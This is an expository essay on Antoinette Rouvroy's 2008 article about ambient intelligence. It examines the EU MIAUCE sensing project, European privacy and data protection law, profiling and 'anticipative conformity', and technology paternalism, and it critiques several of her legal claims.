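# Antoinette Rouvroy on privacy, data protection and ambient intelligence

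## The 2008 paper and the technology and law it examined

*Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence* (2008) is a 51-page article by the Belgian legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, published in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*. The article is about ambient intelligence, a planned environment of embedded sensors and computers that recognises people and adapts to them without being asked. Rouvroy asked whether European privacy and data protection law could preserve people's capacity to form their own personalities in such an environment. She concluded that the law was necessary but not sufficient, partly because the designers of these systems had already gained much of the power to shape public space.

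At the time, Rouvroy worked at the University of Namur's research centre for information technology and law. In the first of her article's two main sections, she explains which features of ambient intelligence threaten autonomy and calls for "democracy-sensitive" design, with guidelines that come out of public deliberation and widen participation in it. In the second, she examines the rights to privacy and data protection and assesses each against the technology.

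### The MIAUCE project

Rouvroy did part of the research inside MIAUCE, an EU-funded engineering project. According to CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, the partners aimed to record where people look, when they blink and how they move, and to adapt information to them accordingly. CORDIS's *How computers can read body language* reported that the partners received just over €2 million. The coordinator, Chaabane Djeraba of the French research organisation CNRS, wanted "a form of ambient intelligence where computers are completely hidden".

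The partners chose three applications. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* (Darquennes, Cornelis and colleagues, 2008), a project report that Rouvroy wrote with seven others, describes them in some detail. For airport safety, ceiling cameras would point at both ends of an escalator. Software would extract shapes and movements from the video, work out the crowd's density, speed and direction, and raise an alarm when the pattern looked abnormal, for instance because someone had fallen and others were piling up behind.

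The marketing application began with four shelves of cereal boxes on a white wall. One camera filmed the shopper's face and another filmed the shelves. The system had to count the people who passed and those who stopped for more than five seconds, and estimate which part of the display they were looking at. For web television, the plan was to film a volunteer, collect the volunteer's stated preferences, read their facial expressions, and use both to build a profile for recommending programmes.

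By October 2010 the partners had prototypes in all three fields, according to *Body language to be read by computers one of new innovative solutions* (2010). The shop work had turned into two products, a counter for pedestrians outside the window and a heat map of movement inside the store. Tilde, a Latvian software company, was commercialising the television system.

The Namur team handled the ethics and the law. It sent the engineers detailed questionnaires and then rewrote each application as a "dark scenario", in which the technology stays the same but its purpose changes. Wright, Gutwirth and colleagues (2008) also used this method in a book on the threats of ambient intelligence. The cereal-shelf cameras might start to record who is looking, sorting shoppers by skin colour or clothing or matching them to a customer database. The escalator software might pick out "abnormal" behaviour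 at a street protest for a repressive government. The exercise had some effect, since Darquennes and colleagues reported that the partners changed their specifications for ethical and legal reasons, including by blurring faces.

In 2008, Rouvroy had only a handful of laboratory set-ups and a set of plans to examine. That helps to explain why she argued from scenarios and offered no measurements of how people behave in such environments.

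### Ambient intelligence in 2008

A group of advisers to the EU's information technology programme first put forward the idea of ambient intelligence in 1999. Rouvroy took her definition from the IST Advisory Group's 2003 report, *Ambient Intelligence*. In the group's vision, people live among interfaces supported by computers inside furniture, clothes, vehicles, roads and "even particles of decorative substances like paint". The environment recognises who is present and what they are like, adapts to their needs, responds to speech and gesture, and may even hold a conversation. It should also be unobtrusive and pleasant, with no steep learning curve.

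The advisers had industrial as well as social motives. They thought ambient intelligence would build on European strengths in mobile networks, consumer electronics and cars. They distinguished it from "pervasive computing" by its focus on what people would do with the technology.

This depended on combining several technologies. Radio tags, or RFID tags, are chips that carry a unique identifier and respond to a wireless reader. They can be put in clothes, travel documents or even a human body. Ubiquitous computing is the spread of computers into the surroundings until people stop noticing them. In *Ambient Intelligence*, Sleep described the European idea as an elaboration of the computer scientist Mark Weiser's "calm" version of ubiquitous computing.

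Ambient intelligence makes decisions through "autonomic profiling", a term Rouvroy took from FIDIS, a European network of researchers on identity. In FIDIS's *RFID, Profiling, and AmI*, machines make most of the adaptive decisions by communicating with one another, and people seldom intervene. FIDIS's *Autonomic profiling, AmI and self-identity* explains that users do not tell the system what they prefer. They trust it to infer their habits and wishes and to adjust the environment accordingly, much as the autonomic nervous system looks after the body without deliberation. The FIDIS researchers granted that this seems to involve a loss of control.

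Rouvroy emphasized users' loss of control. The IST Advisory Group had endorsed the principle that ambient intelligence should be "controllable by ordinary people". She doubted that users could control what information a pervasive and invisible system processes when it records events constantly and automatically, and she called this loss the "unavoidable cost" of entering an ambient intelligence world. "Unavoidable" is probably too strong, because a sensor can notify people and request permission. But every notification makes the system more obtrusive, and nobody had shown how to give users control while keeping the system as unobtrusive as the advisers wanted.

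Rouvroy cautioned that ambient intelligence was "still in its infancy" and only a vision. The advisers themselves wanted planners to treat it as an "imagined concept", not a list of requirements. CORDIS's *Ambient Intelligence*, an announcement from the same period, contained a bolder forecast that information technology would be ubiquitous, invisible and fully adapted to its users by the end of the decade. Some forerunners did exist, and FIDIS counted radio tags, biometric systems and location services on mobile devices among them.

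### The law Rouvroy tested

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with this right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the listed aims, such as national security, public health or the prevention of crime.

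The European Court of Human Rights has read Article 8 broadly. Rouvroy pointed to judgments that extend it to people's relationships with others and their access to their own records. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the Court held that a public employer had breached an employee's privacy by monitoring her email, internet use and telephone calls, and that even logging the date and length of a call and the number dialled could amount to a breach. The Court has also applied Article 8 to dealings between private parties, which Rouvroy noted remained highly controversial. This extension is important for ambient intelligence because the observer may well be a shop or a television provider.

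Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the Convention's right to private life almost word for word. Article 8 of the Charter makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right in itself. It requires that data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. It also gives people the right to see and correct data about them, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance.

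Two directives contained the working rules. Directive 95/46/EC, from 1995, governed the processing of personal data, which it defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced that directive. Directive 2002/58/EC added rules for electronic communications.

The 1995 directive did not cover anonymous data, but the lawyers and engineers in MIAUCE differed on whether anonymising was enough. Djeraba's rule, quoted in *Body language to be read by computers one of new innovative solutions*, was "If we anonymise it's OK, if we don't anonymise it's not OK." Darquennes and colleagues agreed that data protection law would not apply to the escalator system as long as nobody in the images was identifiable at any point. They were still concerned that passengers who notice a camera cannot tell what it does,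 presume that someone may be watching, and may give up behaviour that is legal but unusual.

The escalator case shows why Rouvroy distinguished privacy from data protection. Privacy covers the home, the body, the emotions and a person's relationships with others, as well as personal information. By restricting the use of data on ethnic origin, religion or health, data protection also guards against discrimination, a purpose that has little to do with privacy.

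### Agre's formula and the value of privacy

Rouvroy connected the rights to privacy and data protection using a sentence by the American information scholar Philip Agre, in Agre and Rotenberg (1997), *Technology and Privacy*. In the first half, Agre equates controlling information about oneself with controlling "an aspect of the identity one projects to the world". Rouvroy assigned this half to data protection. In the second half, Agre defines the right to privacy as "freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction of one's own identity".

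Suppose the shop with the cereal shelf records a customer's gaze. If she can see the record, correct it and limit its use, she has some control over the identity she projects. Now suppose the shop uses the record to rearrange what she sees on each visit, so that her tastes gradually settle into the pattern it predicted. Even if the record is entirely accurate, the shop is constraining the person she becomes. The second half of Agre's definition covers this case. The word "unreasonable" in it is hard to apply because parents, schools and advertisers also shape people, and Rouvroy gave no test for separating permissible influences from the rest. She left legislatures and courts to decide that by balancing interests.

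Rouvroy argued that even if autonomy is what matters, the law cannot protect it directly, because its conditions are too varied and subjective to secure. She saw autonomy as a capability that people have to a greater or lesser degree, and that the state can no more provide than musical talent or happiness. A right to autonomy would also have odd results, because parents would need to justify every restriction they placed on a child.

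The law can respect the choices people make and protect some of the conditions under which they learn to choose. Privacy and data protection do this, and Rouvroy called them the closest legal "proxies" for the moral concept of autonomy. Their value is therefore "intermediate", meaning that they are worth having for the sake of the capacities they support, and their content should change as the threats to those capacities change. Rules that covered only intimate matters may have been enough when walls and poor memories protected everything else, but Rouvroy thought they would not be enough once systems recorded trivial behaviour in public places and drew inferences from it.

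She also argued that privacy has a "social-structural" value, meaning a value to democratic society as a whole. She drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. Such discussion needs participants who can reflect on their own preferences and govern themselves accordingly (Rouvroy's "deliberative autonomy"), and these people need rights that protect their private lives. But those rights are legal norms, so their validity also depends on public deliberation, and private and public autonomy therefore arise together.

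Privacy gives people room to think differently from the majority, revise what they want, and live in lawful but unpopular ways. One of Rouvroy's examples was *I v. United Kingdom* (2002), in which the Court found that the state had violated a transsexual woman's right to privacy by failing to legally recognise her new sexual identity.

Rouvroy was writing against the view that privacy is harmful to society. Richard Posner, an American law and economics scholar, had argued in 1978 that people should have no right to conceal material facts about themselves, because hiding a criminal record or poor health lets them sell their services for more than they are worth. Rouvroy replied that a fact's economic relevance does not by itself entitle anyone to know it, and that basic goods stay within everyone's reach partly because insurers and employers don't know some things about people. Both nonetheless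 treat privacy as a means to an end, which is wealth for Posner and democracy for Rouvroy. This gives Rouvroy a public reason for protecting privacy, but it also makes the right depend on a judgment about what democracy needs at a given time.

Lior Strahilevitz raised a more awkward objection in 2007. Employers who cannot see an applicant's record may use race or sex as a rough guide instead, so giving them more information could reduce discrimination. Rouvroy thought this "easily dismissed", arguing that past convictions or illnesses may have no bearing on the job and that extra information would probably give prejudiced employers more grounds to discriminate. She may be right about the effect of extra information, but that is an empirical question, and she offered no evidence on it.

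Rouvroy agreed more with the writer David Brin, who had proposed that everyone should be transparent to everyone else. She accepted that this would remove the power that comes from knowing what others do not. But it would not help dissenters, who would live in full view of the majority. Her case against total transparency has to rest on the formation of the person, which is the second half of Agre's formula.

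Rouvroy argues that ambient intelligence poses two unprecedented challenges to the formation of the subject. First, profiling and constant observation may interfere with what Foucault called "subjectivation", the process by which someone becomes a subject who can speak and answer for themselves. People conform in advance to what they think an observer expects, and classifications can help to produce the people they describe. Second, agency spreads from human beings into networks of people, devices and software, while the law still treats decisions as made by a human being.

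## How profiling affects autonomy in personalised television and at work

Rouvroy worried more that a service like MIAUCE's web television would help create people's tastes than that it would discover them. She called this power "performativity", meaning that a classification helps bring about what it claims to describe.

In Rouvroy's account, the designers of these systems sort people into categories that predict something useful to a marketer, an insurer or a police force, and have no interest in the full complexity of any one person. The system then arranges each person's surroundings to match their category, and people make choices and form a picture of themselves within those surroundings. Rouvroy expected people who fit the pattern to be rewarded, and those who did not to be monitored more closely or given less access, so that profiles would reinforce existing norms.

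### Hacking's looping effect

Rouvroy took the core of this argument from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking argued that people are "moving targets" for the sciences that classify them. Experts define a kind of person, the definition affects the people it covers, and their changed behaviour then alters the definition. Hacking called this the "looping effect". When it produces a kind of person who did not exist before, he called it "making up people".

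His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and their first patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists attributed the condition to repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse, and patients then retrieved such memories. The more bizarre symptoms became part of the standard diagnosis.

Hacking thought it pointless to argue about whether there were "really" any multiple personalities in 1955. He claimed that having multiple personalities was not a way to be a person in 1955, because nobody experienced themselves or dealt with their friends and employers in that way. By 1985 people did. He made the same claim about high-functioning autism, although he had no doubt that people with the condition existed before it had a name. So "making up" people does not mean the condition is fake.

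An invented example shows how this could apply to television. When a service offers equal numbers of documentaries and films, a viewer picks documentaries 60% of the time and films 40%. The service concludes that she prefers documentaries and gives them nine of every ten slots. If her choices follow her taste multiplied by the number of slots, documentaries have a weight of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and films 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so documentaries make up 5.4/5.8, or 93%, of what she watches. This seems to confirm the profile, although her taste has not changed. If the service then keeps allotting slots in proportion to what she last watched, documentaries rise to 95% in the next round and continue to rise after that.

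In a case like this, the record can change, the options can narrow, or the person can change. Here the record has changed from 60% to 93%, but an engineer who knows what the service offered can correct it by dividing each weight by its number of slots, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The options have also narrowed, and recalculating the weights can't fix that, because a viewer who wants a film still has only one slot in ten to find it in.

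The example assumes that the viewer herself has not changed. In a real case, the service could test this by going back to equal offers and seeing whether she returns to 60%. If she did not, her taste would have shifted, perhaps only through habit. Hacking's claim is about change in the person, which requires more than a shift in taste. She would have to come to see herself as a documentary person and live accordingly.

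Clinics, annual conferences, training weekends and talk shows spread the idea of what a "multiple" was like, which helped keep Hacking's loop going for multiple personality. A television service lacks much of this, and a viewer may never learn which category she is in. Rouvroy acknowledged in a footnote that Hacking was writing about the human sciences and not about ambient intelligence, but she did not discuss whether this difference matters. It probably does, because the loop is most plausible where the service shows people their category or where others treat them according to it. Hacking also mentioned a rival view, on which treatments change people and ideas do not, and a hidden recommender fits that view better than it fits his own.

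### What consent is worth

Rouvroy used performativity to ask what a viewer's consent to further profiling is worth if the service has already shaped the preferences behind it. She left the question open, but she feared a situation in which "no elsewhere exists" from which people could contest what the technology offers them.

If only the service's record of a viewer is wrong, her consent still expresses her own taste, though she may be agreeing to a service that misjudges her. If her options have narrowed, she is comparing the service with alternatives she rarely sees. If she herself has changed, her consent expresses a preference that the service helped to create, which is the case that troubled Rouvroy most.

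When a viewer consents on her first day, the service has not yet influenced her preferences. The problem then is that she cannot know how it will change her menu over the next two years. The circularity that worried Rouvroy arises later, when the service asks her to renew or extend her consent.

Rouvroy's argument would rule out all consent if any influence on a preference made consent worthless, because nobody forms preferences without influence. Her idea of deliberative autonomy suggests a more usable standard, which is whether viewers can find out how the service built their menu, look at a different one, and change their minds. With a single television service, viewers usually have an "elsewhere", such as friends, newspapers or a rival provider. Her argument is much stronger for the environment she was considering, in which the shop, the street and the office all adapt to the same profile.

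### Sensors at work

An employee has fewer alternatives than a television viewer, and whoever observes her has power over her income. Rouvroy's workplace example was *Monitoring Group Activities* (2007), a patent application that Microsoft filed in June 2006. It describes software that monitors what employees do on their computers and phones, detects who is struggling, and can put them in touch with a colleague who has done similar work. Sensors could also track heart rate, blood pressure, skin response, brain signals and facial expressions for signs of frustration that would prompt such help.

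Rouvroy described this as a way for managers to monitor performance and did not mention the offer of help, but the application does support her reading. It lists an employee's "physiological and emotional state" among the data that the software would process to assess performance and allocate staff. The software could also compare people doing similar work and identify the "lower performers" for retraining or different tasks. One possible measure of performance is the number of requests for assistance, and a sensor reading could trigger a request without the employee asking, so a frustrated expression could count against the employee. Employees could opt out of receiving or giving assistance, but that is not the same as opting out of the monitoring.

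EDRi's *New spying tools patented by Microsoft* (2008), a news item from a European digital rights group, reported unions' fears that employers would dismiss people on the basis of psychological profiles. Microsoft had only applied for a patent at that point. In January 2013 the US patent office granted one to Macbeth, Fernandez and colleagues (2013) for *Monitoring group activities*, with narrower coverage of bodily monitoring. The first claim requires no bodily sensors and relies on overrunning tasks and patterns in the activity data. Another requires sensors that detect frustration in facial movements or expressions. Heart rate appears in the description but not in the claims, which define what a patent protects.

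A patent does not show that a company built the system, but Microsoft remained interested in the field. GeekWire reported that the company later applied to patent a system for scoring the quality of meetings from body language and facial expressions. EU law now prohibits most uses of AI to infer emotions at work.

### Anticipative conformity

Rouvroy thought that constant observation and profiling give people strong incentives to conform in advance to an observer's expectations, which she called "anticipative conformity". Microsoft's inventors unintentionally gave a good example when they suggested that an employee who is browsing the internet may be easier to interrupt, and so a suitable person to help a colleague. An employee who knows this has a reason to keep a spreadsheet open at all times, even if nobody reprimands her. She may also learn to keep a calm face during a difficult task,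 though her heart rate is harder to control.

This is a change in the employee's behaviour, but not necessarily in who she is as a person. She might drop the calm face as soon as she gets home. Rouvroy needs to show that the person changes, because her subject is the formation of the self, but she offered no measurements of either effect. The closest she came was a list of the effects of surveillance from the American scholar John Gilliom, who had studied the surveillance of poor people. The list includes degradation, loss of control and the fear of departing from unknown norms, all of which fit her argument. But Gilliom especially emphasised the last item, "the need or desire to break the rules", which counts against her argument.

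Hacking also left room for resistance. Doctors had classified homosexuality as a medical condition, and gay pride gave gay people back some control over the classification. People under observation may conform, evade or openly resist, and Rouvroy did not explain when to expect each response. Researchers could test for conformity by comparing employees who know their employer is monitoring them with similar monitored employees who do not. To find out whether monitoring had changed the employees themselves, researchers would also have to follow them after it stopped.

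The argument is also hard to reconcile with Rouvroy's own account of ambient systems. People conform in advance only if they know or suspect that someone is watching, but she wrote that these systems are meant to "disappear from human consciousness", so that individuals may not even be aware of their presence.

Partial awareness may reconcile the two claims to some extent. The escalator passengers in MIAUCE could see a camera without knowing what it did, and an employee may remember that her employer has installed monitoring software but forget about it for hours at a time. Such awareness could make people cautious in a vague, general way. Where people notice nothing, the influence has to work through the options that the system shows them, as in the television example.

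Telling people about a sensor makes informed consent possible, but it also makes them self-conscious and gives them a reason to conform. Concealing the sensor avoids this but leaves them no chance to refuse. Rouvroy did not address this conflict in 2008, although it affects the choice of remedy. She later reversed her position on conformity.

### Why expectations of privacy are a poor test

Notice causes a related problem in American law. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly made the right to privacy depend on whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Rouvroy objected that surveillance itself lowers this expectation. If every office installs sensors, employees stop expecting not to be monitored, and under this test they lose protection when they most need it.

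She added that surveillance can still invade privacy when people know about it. Cameras in a public toilet do so even with a sign on the door, and so does an employer who measures employees' productivity in real time with their knowledge. Expectations play a smaller part in European law, although in *Copland* the Court relied partly on the fact that nobody had told the employee that her employer might monitor her calls. Rouvroy thought that falling expectations would do damage in Europe too, because people who are used to observation are less likely to claim their rights or refuse consent.

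Defenders of the American test could reply that "reasonable" refers to what people are entitled to expect, whatever they have become used to. This avoids the circularity, but courts then need some other way to decide what people are entitled to expect. Rouvroy preferred to decide this directly by weighing the employee's interests against the employer's reasons for interfering with them.

### Why not let the employer know?

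Several American scholars argued that the employee's interest deserves little weight. Posner, who thought that privacy mostly hides discreditable facts, would protect information only if it is a by-product of socially productive activity and forced disclosure would weaken the incentive to engage in that activity. He concluded that the law should generally protect trade secrets but not most facts about individuals. Rouvroy replied that this approach disregards fairness and could widen the power gap between employers and workers.

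Rouvroy could have used Posner's own test to argue against him. Signs of frustration are a by-product of productive work, and an employee whose strain shows up in her appraisal has a reason to avoid difficult tasks. Anticipative conformity is also a problem for Posner's assumption that disclosure gives the employer an accurate picture, because employees who control their facial expressions for the sensor make that picture less accurate.

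Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar, wanted to leave the matter to bargaining. In his view, the employer may ask anything, the applicant may refuse to answer, and the information stays private if concealment is worth more to the applicant than disclosure is to the employer. An employer that pays for health care has a stronger interest in whether the employee smokes or exercises. Rouvroy objected that Epstein presumes employers are entitled to any information they have an interest in, when by social convention much of an employee's life outside work is none of the employer's business.

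That is a little unfair to Epstein, who let the applicant refuse to disclose information. But refusing may not help much, because once applicants with favourable facts volunteer them, an employer can treat silence as a bad sign. Sensors weaken the bargaining model further, since an employee can decline to answer a question but may not know what her employer is inferring from her pulse.

Strahilevitz objects that employers who cannot see records fall back on race or sex. This objection is harder to answer because it appeals to equality, which Rouvroy also valued. Strahilevitz (2008), in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, the published version of the essay she was answering, relied mainly on a survey by the economists Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, who asked employers about their most recent hire for a job that did not require a college degree. Among employers who checked criminal records, 24%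 had hired an African American, compared with 14.8% of those who did not. The difference was larger among employers unwilling to hire ex-offenders, and it persisted when the economists accounted for the racial mix of applicants. But employers who run checks may differ from others in ways that a survey does not capture.

Strahilevitz acknowledged that other studies conflicted. Keith Finlay found that putting criminal records online was associated with a fall of slightly more than 2% in the employment of young African American men. Shawn Bushway, using much the same data, found higher wages for African Americans in the states with the most accessible records.

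Later research on "ban the box" laws, which delay the point at which an employer may ask about criminal records, has not settled the matter. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, used differences in when and where these laws took effect. They found that, among young, low-skilled men, the laws reduced the probability of employment by 3.4 percentage points for Black men and 2.3 points for Hispanic men. Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the coding of the laws and reran the analysis in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*. The result remained in one large government survey, the Current Population Survey, but in another, the American Community Survey, they could no longer rule out that the laws had no effect. All of this research is about how employers narrow the options of the people they classify, and it does not test whether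 classification changes those people.

Rouvroy's quick dismissal of Strahilevitz therefore fails. Her point that criminal convictions may be irrelevant to the job doesn't answer his argument, which requires only that employers care about convictions and use race to guess who has one when they cannot check. Finlay's result gives some support to her prediction that more information would mostly feed prejudice, but the evidence as a whole is too mixed to justify dismissing Strahilevitz's argument.

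Rouvroy could have given Strahilevitz a better reply. His argument works best for a definite fact about an individual, such as a conviction, which replaces a guess based on group membership. Profiling in Rouvroy's sense produces more guesses of that kind, because it predicts what a person will do from what people with similar data have done. An employer who learns that an applicant has no criminal record can stop using race as a substitute for that fact, but one who learns that people with her sleep pattern and facial expressions tend to resign early has acquired a new stereotype. In the working-paper version of *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, Strahilevitz (2007) also identified situations in which publishing private information would be a poor way to reduce discrimination. His argument may justify opening some records to employers, but it gives them little reason to measure an employee's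 heart rate.

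## Data protection law tested on a supermarket and a car

Directive 95/46/EC largely determined whether a shop or an employer could collect such data. Rouvroy reviewed its main rules and concluded that ambient intelligence strained almost all of them. One of her examples, which she described in a single sentence, was a supermarket that tracks what its customers choose. Applying the directive to one of those customers shows which of her objections hold.

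Suppose a supermarket puts a radio tag in every product and reads the tags as customers leave, so that nobody has to stop at a till. One customer buys halal meat, a packet of antihistamines and some cereal. The supermarket charges her account, keeps a record of what she bought, and uses it to choose the offers she sees on her next visit.

### Personal and sensitive data

The directive covered the record only if it was personal data. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, read that term very broadly. As Rouvroy summarised the group's opinion, the information could be true or false, fact or opinion, and in any format. Information related to a person if it was about them, if someone used it to evaluate or influence them, or if its use was likely to affect their rights and interests. Even the length and speed of a queue could be personal data about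 the employee serving it.

The English Court of Appeal had taken a much narrower view in *Durant v. Financial Services Authority* (2003), which limited personal data to information that is "biographical in a significant sense". A profile built from a year of groceries would probably pass that test, though data about a single box of cereal might not. Rouvroy left open which reading would prevail.

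FIDIS's *Analysis of the legal framework* raised a harder case, in which the shop does not know the customer's name but recognises her on each visit by the radio tag in her watch. FIDIS complained that the regulators' opinion did not make clear whether she was "identifiable". This is a serious gap for ambient intelligence, because a system can recognise someone and adapt to her without any record of who she is. FIDIS also pointed out that whether someone is identifiable can change over time. If a shop keeps data for ten years, it has to consider that someone may find a way to identify the customer in the ninth year.

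Article 8 of the directive gave extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and to data about health or sex life. Its exceptions included explicit consent, medical care, and data that a person had manifestly made public. Rouvroy wrote that such data "may never be processed", which is wrong, and her own footnote reproduces the exceptions. The supermarket could record purchases that revealed such data if the customer explicitly agreed, unless national law ruled this out. It could not rely on its commercial interests alone, as it might for other data.

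Her point about inference is much better. The shop's database has no column for religion, but a customer's diet may indicate one, and a medicine may indicate an illness. If every purchase that supports such a guess counts as sensitive data, nearly all shopping records do, and the special category no longer separates sensitive data from ordinary data. If only explicit labels count, the shop can work out a customer's religion without the rule applying. The directive did not define where the line fell between these two readings.

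### Purpose and consent

Article 6 required the shop to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", to avoid incompatible further uses, and to keep the data relevant and not excessive. Charging the customer requires a list of items and prices, while choosing offers requires a longer history. A use that nobody has thought of yet could require any data. Rouvroy thought these principles would be difficult to follow when designers cannot define the purposes in advance and the system records everything by default. FIDIS made the same point, describing the whole concept of ambient intelligence as "data maximisation".

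However, a rule isn't inadequate just because a new technology would break it. A shop that cannot say why it keeps a record is doing what Article 6 was meant to prevent. Rouvroy identified the conflict between the principle and the technology but didn't say which should give way. FIDIS's *The need for a paradigm shift* did address that choice. It concluded that ambient intelligence "cannot develop at all if the current framework is applied". FIDIS doubted that anyone could enforce the framework strictly enough to stop the technology, questioned whether an increasingly outdated view of the world should hold it back, and called for new norms.

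She also asked what would happen to the legal requirement of informed consent to "any processing" once people stopped noticing the technology. But Article 7 of the directive, which she quoted in full, listed consent as only one of six grounds for processing data, so the directive did not require it for all processing. The supermarket could charge the customer's account because their contract required it. It might also claim a legitimate interest in marketing, unless the customer's rights outweighed it. FIDIS thought it an open question whether marketing qualified as a legitimate interest.

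This correction makes the customer's position worse. Rouvroy worried that a service might shape people's preferences before asking for their consent, but a shop that relies on another legal ground does not have to ask for it.

Where the shop did need consent, Rouvroy doubted that it could infer consent from the customer's use of the system. FIDIS added that people usually consent by signing something or pressing a button, and an ambient system may not let them do either. It suggested that customers could carry a device that negotiates consent for them. That would save them from constant requests, but it would not help much if every shop in town insisted on the same terms. FIDIS itself asked whether consent to something "practically unavoidable" could be valid at all.

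### Notice and access

Articles 10 and 11 required the shop to tell the customer who controlled the data and for what purposes, and to add details such as the recipients when needed for fairness. Article 10 applied to data the shop collected from her, and Article 11 to data it obtained elsewhere. Rouvroy concluded that invisible terminals and decentralised services were "de facto incompatible with the principle of transparency".

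This goes too far for the terminals, because a shop can hide its tag readers and still put a notice at the entrance. Decentralised services are a more serious problem. If the shop, a payment company and an advertiser each process part of the record, the customer may receive three accurate notices and still not know what the companies do with the record together. A notice also cannot state the purpose of the processing if nobody has chosen it yet.

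Article 12 let the customer see the data and have errors corrected. Rouvroy observed that very few people use such rights and offered two reasons. Most people think privacy protects intimate or sensitive information, so they don't worry about a record of their groceries. And a supermarket can reward disclosure immediately, whereas the benefits of control are remote. She gave no figures, but both reasons are plausible. Customers are wrong not to worry about their grocery records if, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held and Rouvroy agreed, trivial facts from different settings can add up to very precise knowledge of a person.

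### The rule Rouvroy left out

Rouvroy did not mention Article 15, which the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) described in *Minding the machine* as the directive's only provision dealing directly with automated profiling. The article gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Bygrave identified four conditions for this right: a decision was made, it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person, it rested solely on automated processing, and the data were intended to evaluate aspects of the person such as creditworthiness or conduct.

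Choosing which cereal to advertise to the customer would probably not qualify under Article 15. According to Bygrave, the European Commission seems to have thought that sending a brochure to people selected by computer did not affect them significantly. Charging the customer more than others, or refusing to sell her something, might well qualify. Rouvroy had argued that "dynamic pricing" of essential goods was incompatible with common views of fairness, so Article 15 would have given her a legal basis for that complaint.

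It would also have helped with her demand that people be able to challenge profiles in court. Article 12 gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those covered by Article 15. Bygrave inferred that organisations would have to understand and document how their own systems reached a decision. He also noticed that Article 15 referred to "data" and not "personal data", so it might cover some profiles built from records that name nobody. That could have helped the customer with the tagged watch.

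The right had severe limits, though. It restricted the use of profiles but not their creation, and countries could leave each person to invoke it. On Bygrave's reading, a shop that received an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Article 15 also applied only to individual decisions, while the harm that most concerned Rouvroy, a gradual shaping of the person, could come from thousands of adjustments that were each too small to be covered.

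### The car that will not start

A car illustrates more clearly Rouvroy's concern about distributed agency, in which people, devices and software jointly produce an outcome that no single person decided. The car's sensors detect alcohol on the driver's breath and stop the engine from starting, even in an emergency. Rouvroy took the example from Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas, who used it to explain "technology paternalism".

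*Technology Paternalism* (Pallas and Spiekermann, 2005) introduced the term for the possibility that machines' autonomous actions might subdue people. *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008) quotes their fuller definition, in which technology paternalism differs from ordinary paternalism because the machine acts by itself and people may be unable to overrule its coded rules. Another of Pallas and Spiekermann's examples was a car that beeps when someone has not fastened their seat belt. A driver can ignore the beeping, but she cannot drive off if the engine will not start until she fastens her belt. Rouvroy described this as the difference between obedience and total compliance.

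The alcohol sensor protects other road users as well as the driver, so it is not purely paternalistic and is easier to justify than the seat-belt alarm. It causes difficulty only in exceptional cases. Suppose a driver has drunk two glasses of wine when her child stops breathing, and no ambulance is nearby. In an ordinary car, she could drive to the hospital and later argue in court that she had no alternative. A car with the sensor would prevent her from driving, so no court would consider whether the offence was excusable. Rouvroy asked what happens to people's ability to contest a prohibition when technology makes it impossible to break.

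No single person decided that this driver should stay at home. A legislator may have set the alcohol limit, a supplier calibrated the sensor, programmers wrote a rule without exceptions, and the manufacturer installed it. Spiekermann and Pallas insisted that people still hold the power, and Nova reports that they named engineers, marketers and regulators as the likely holders. Who these people are matters a great deal. Brey (2006), for example, imagined a car that starts only after a camera has determined that the driver is male.

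Rouvroy expected distributed agency to disrupt legal liability, because the law presumes that only human beings act when it assigns responsibility. She quoted a Swiss technology assessment in which Hilty and colleagues warned that nobody can isolate the cause of damage when hardware, programs and networked data combine. A growing part of daily life might then escape liability.

This exaggerates how much the law depends on finding someone's intention. European law had made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault since 1985. If the sensor mistook mouthwash for wine and the child was harmed as a result, the family could bring a claim against the manufacturer, although they would have to prove the defect and the harm it caused.

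The case is harder if the sensor works perfectly. The driver had been drinking, and the car did what its makers intended. A court would have to decide whether a car without an emergency override is as safe as people are entitled to expect, which is a question about design, not about where agency lies. The Swiss warning better fits a more complicated car, such as one that combines the breath test with readings from a wristband and a risk score from an insurer, because the combination might go wrong even if every component met its specification.

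Pallas and Spiekermann proposed a general "right for the last word". The car could have an override that starts the engine and records its use, so the driver would have to justify herself afterwards. Some drunk drivers would use it without an emergency, and legislators would have to weigh the resulting crashes against the emergencies in which it helped.

### Democracy-sensitive design and ambient law

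Rouvroy's own remedy was for the law to delegate some of its power to designers. In her view, designers solve problems but also frame them to suit the solutions they can offer. Even a patent can be political, because whoever owns the patent on a basic component, such as a radio tag, can influence how the whole environment develops.

Rouvroy therefore wanted "democracy-sensitive" design, which for the car would mean a public debate about the alcohol limit, the override and access to the car's records before manufacturers wrote these decisions into the software. But she did not specify who should take part, at what stage, or whether the result would bind a company that disagreed. Without these details, a manufacturer could hold a consultation and then build the car it had already planned.

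Mireille Hildebrandt and Bert-Jaap Koops, who edited the FIDIS report, called their alternative "ambient law". FIDIS argued that written rules could not keep up with systems that profile people continuously and in real time, so legislators should have legal norms built into the technology. The supermarket's system might have to reveal which profile it had applied to a customer and on what grounds, because nobody can challenge an automated decision without knowing that it happened. FIDIS called such tools "transparency-enhancing technologies".

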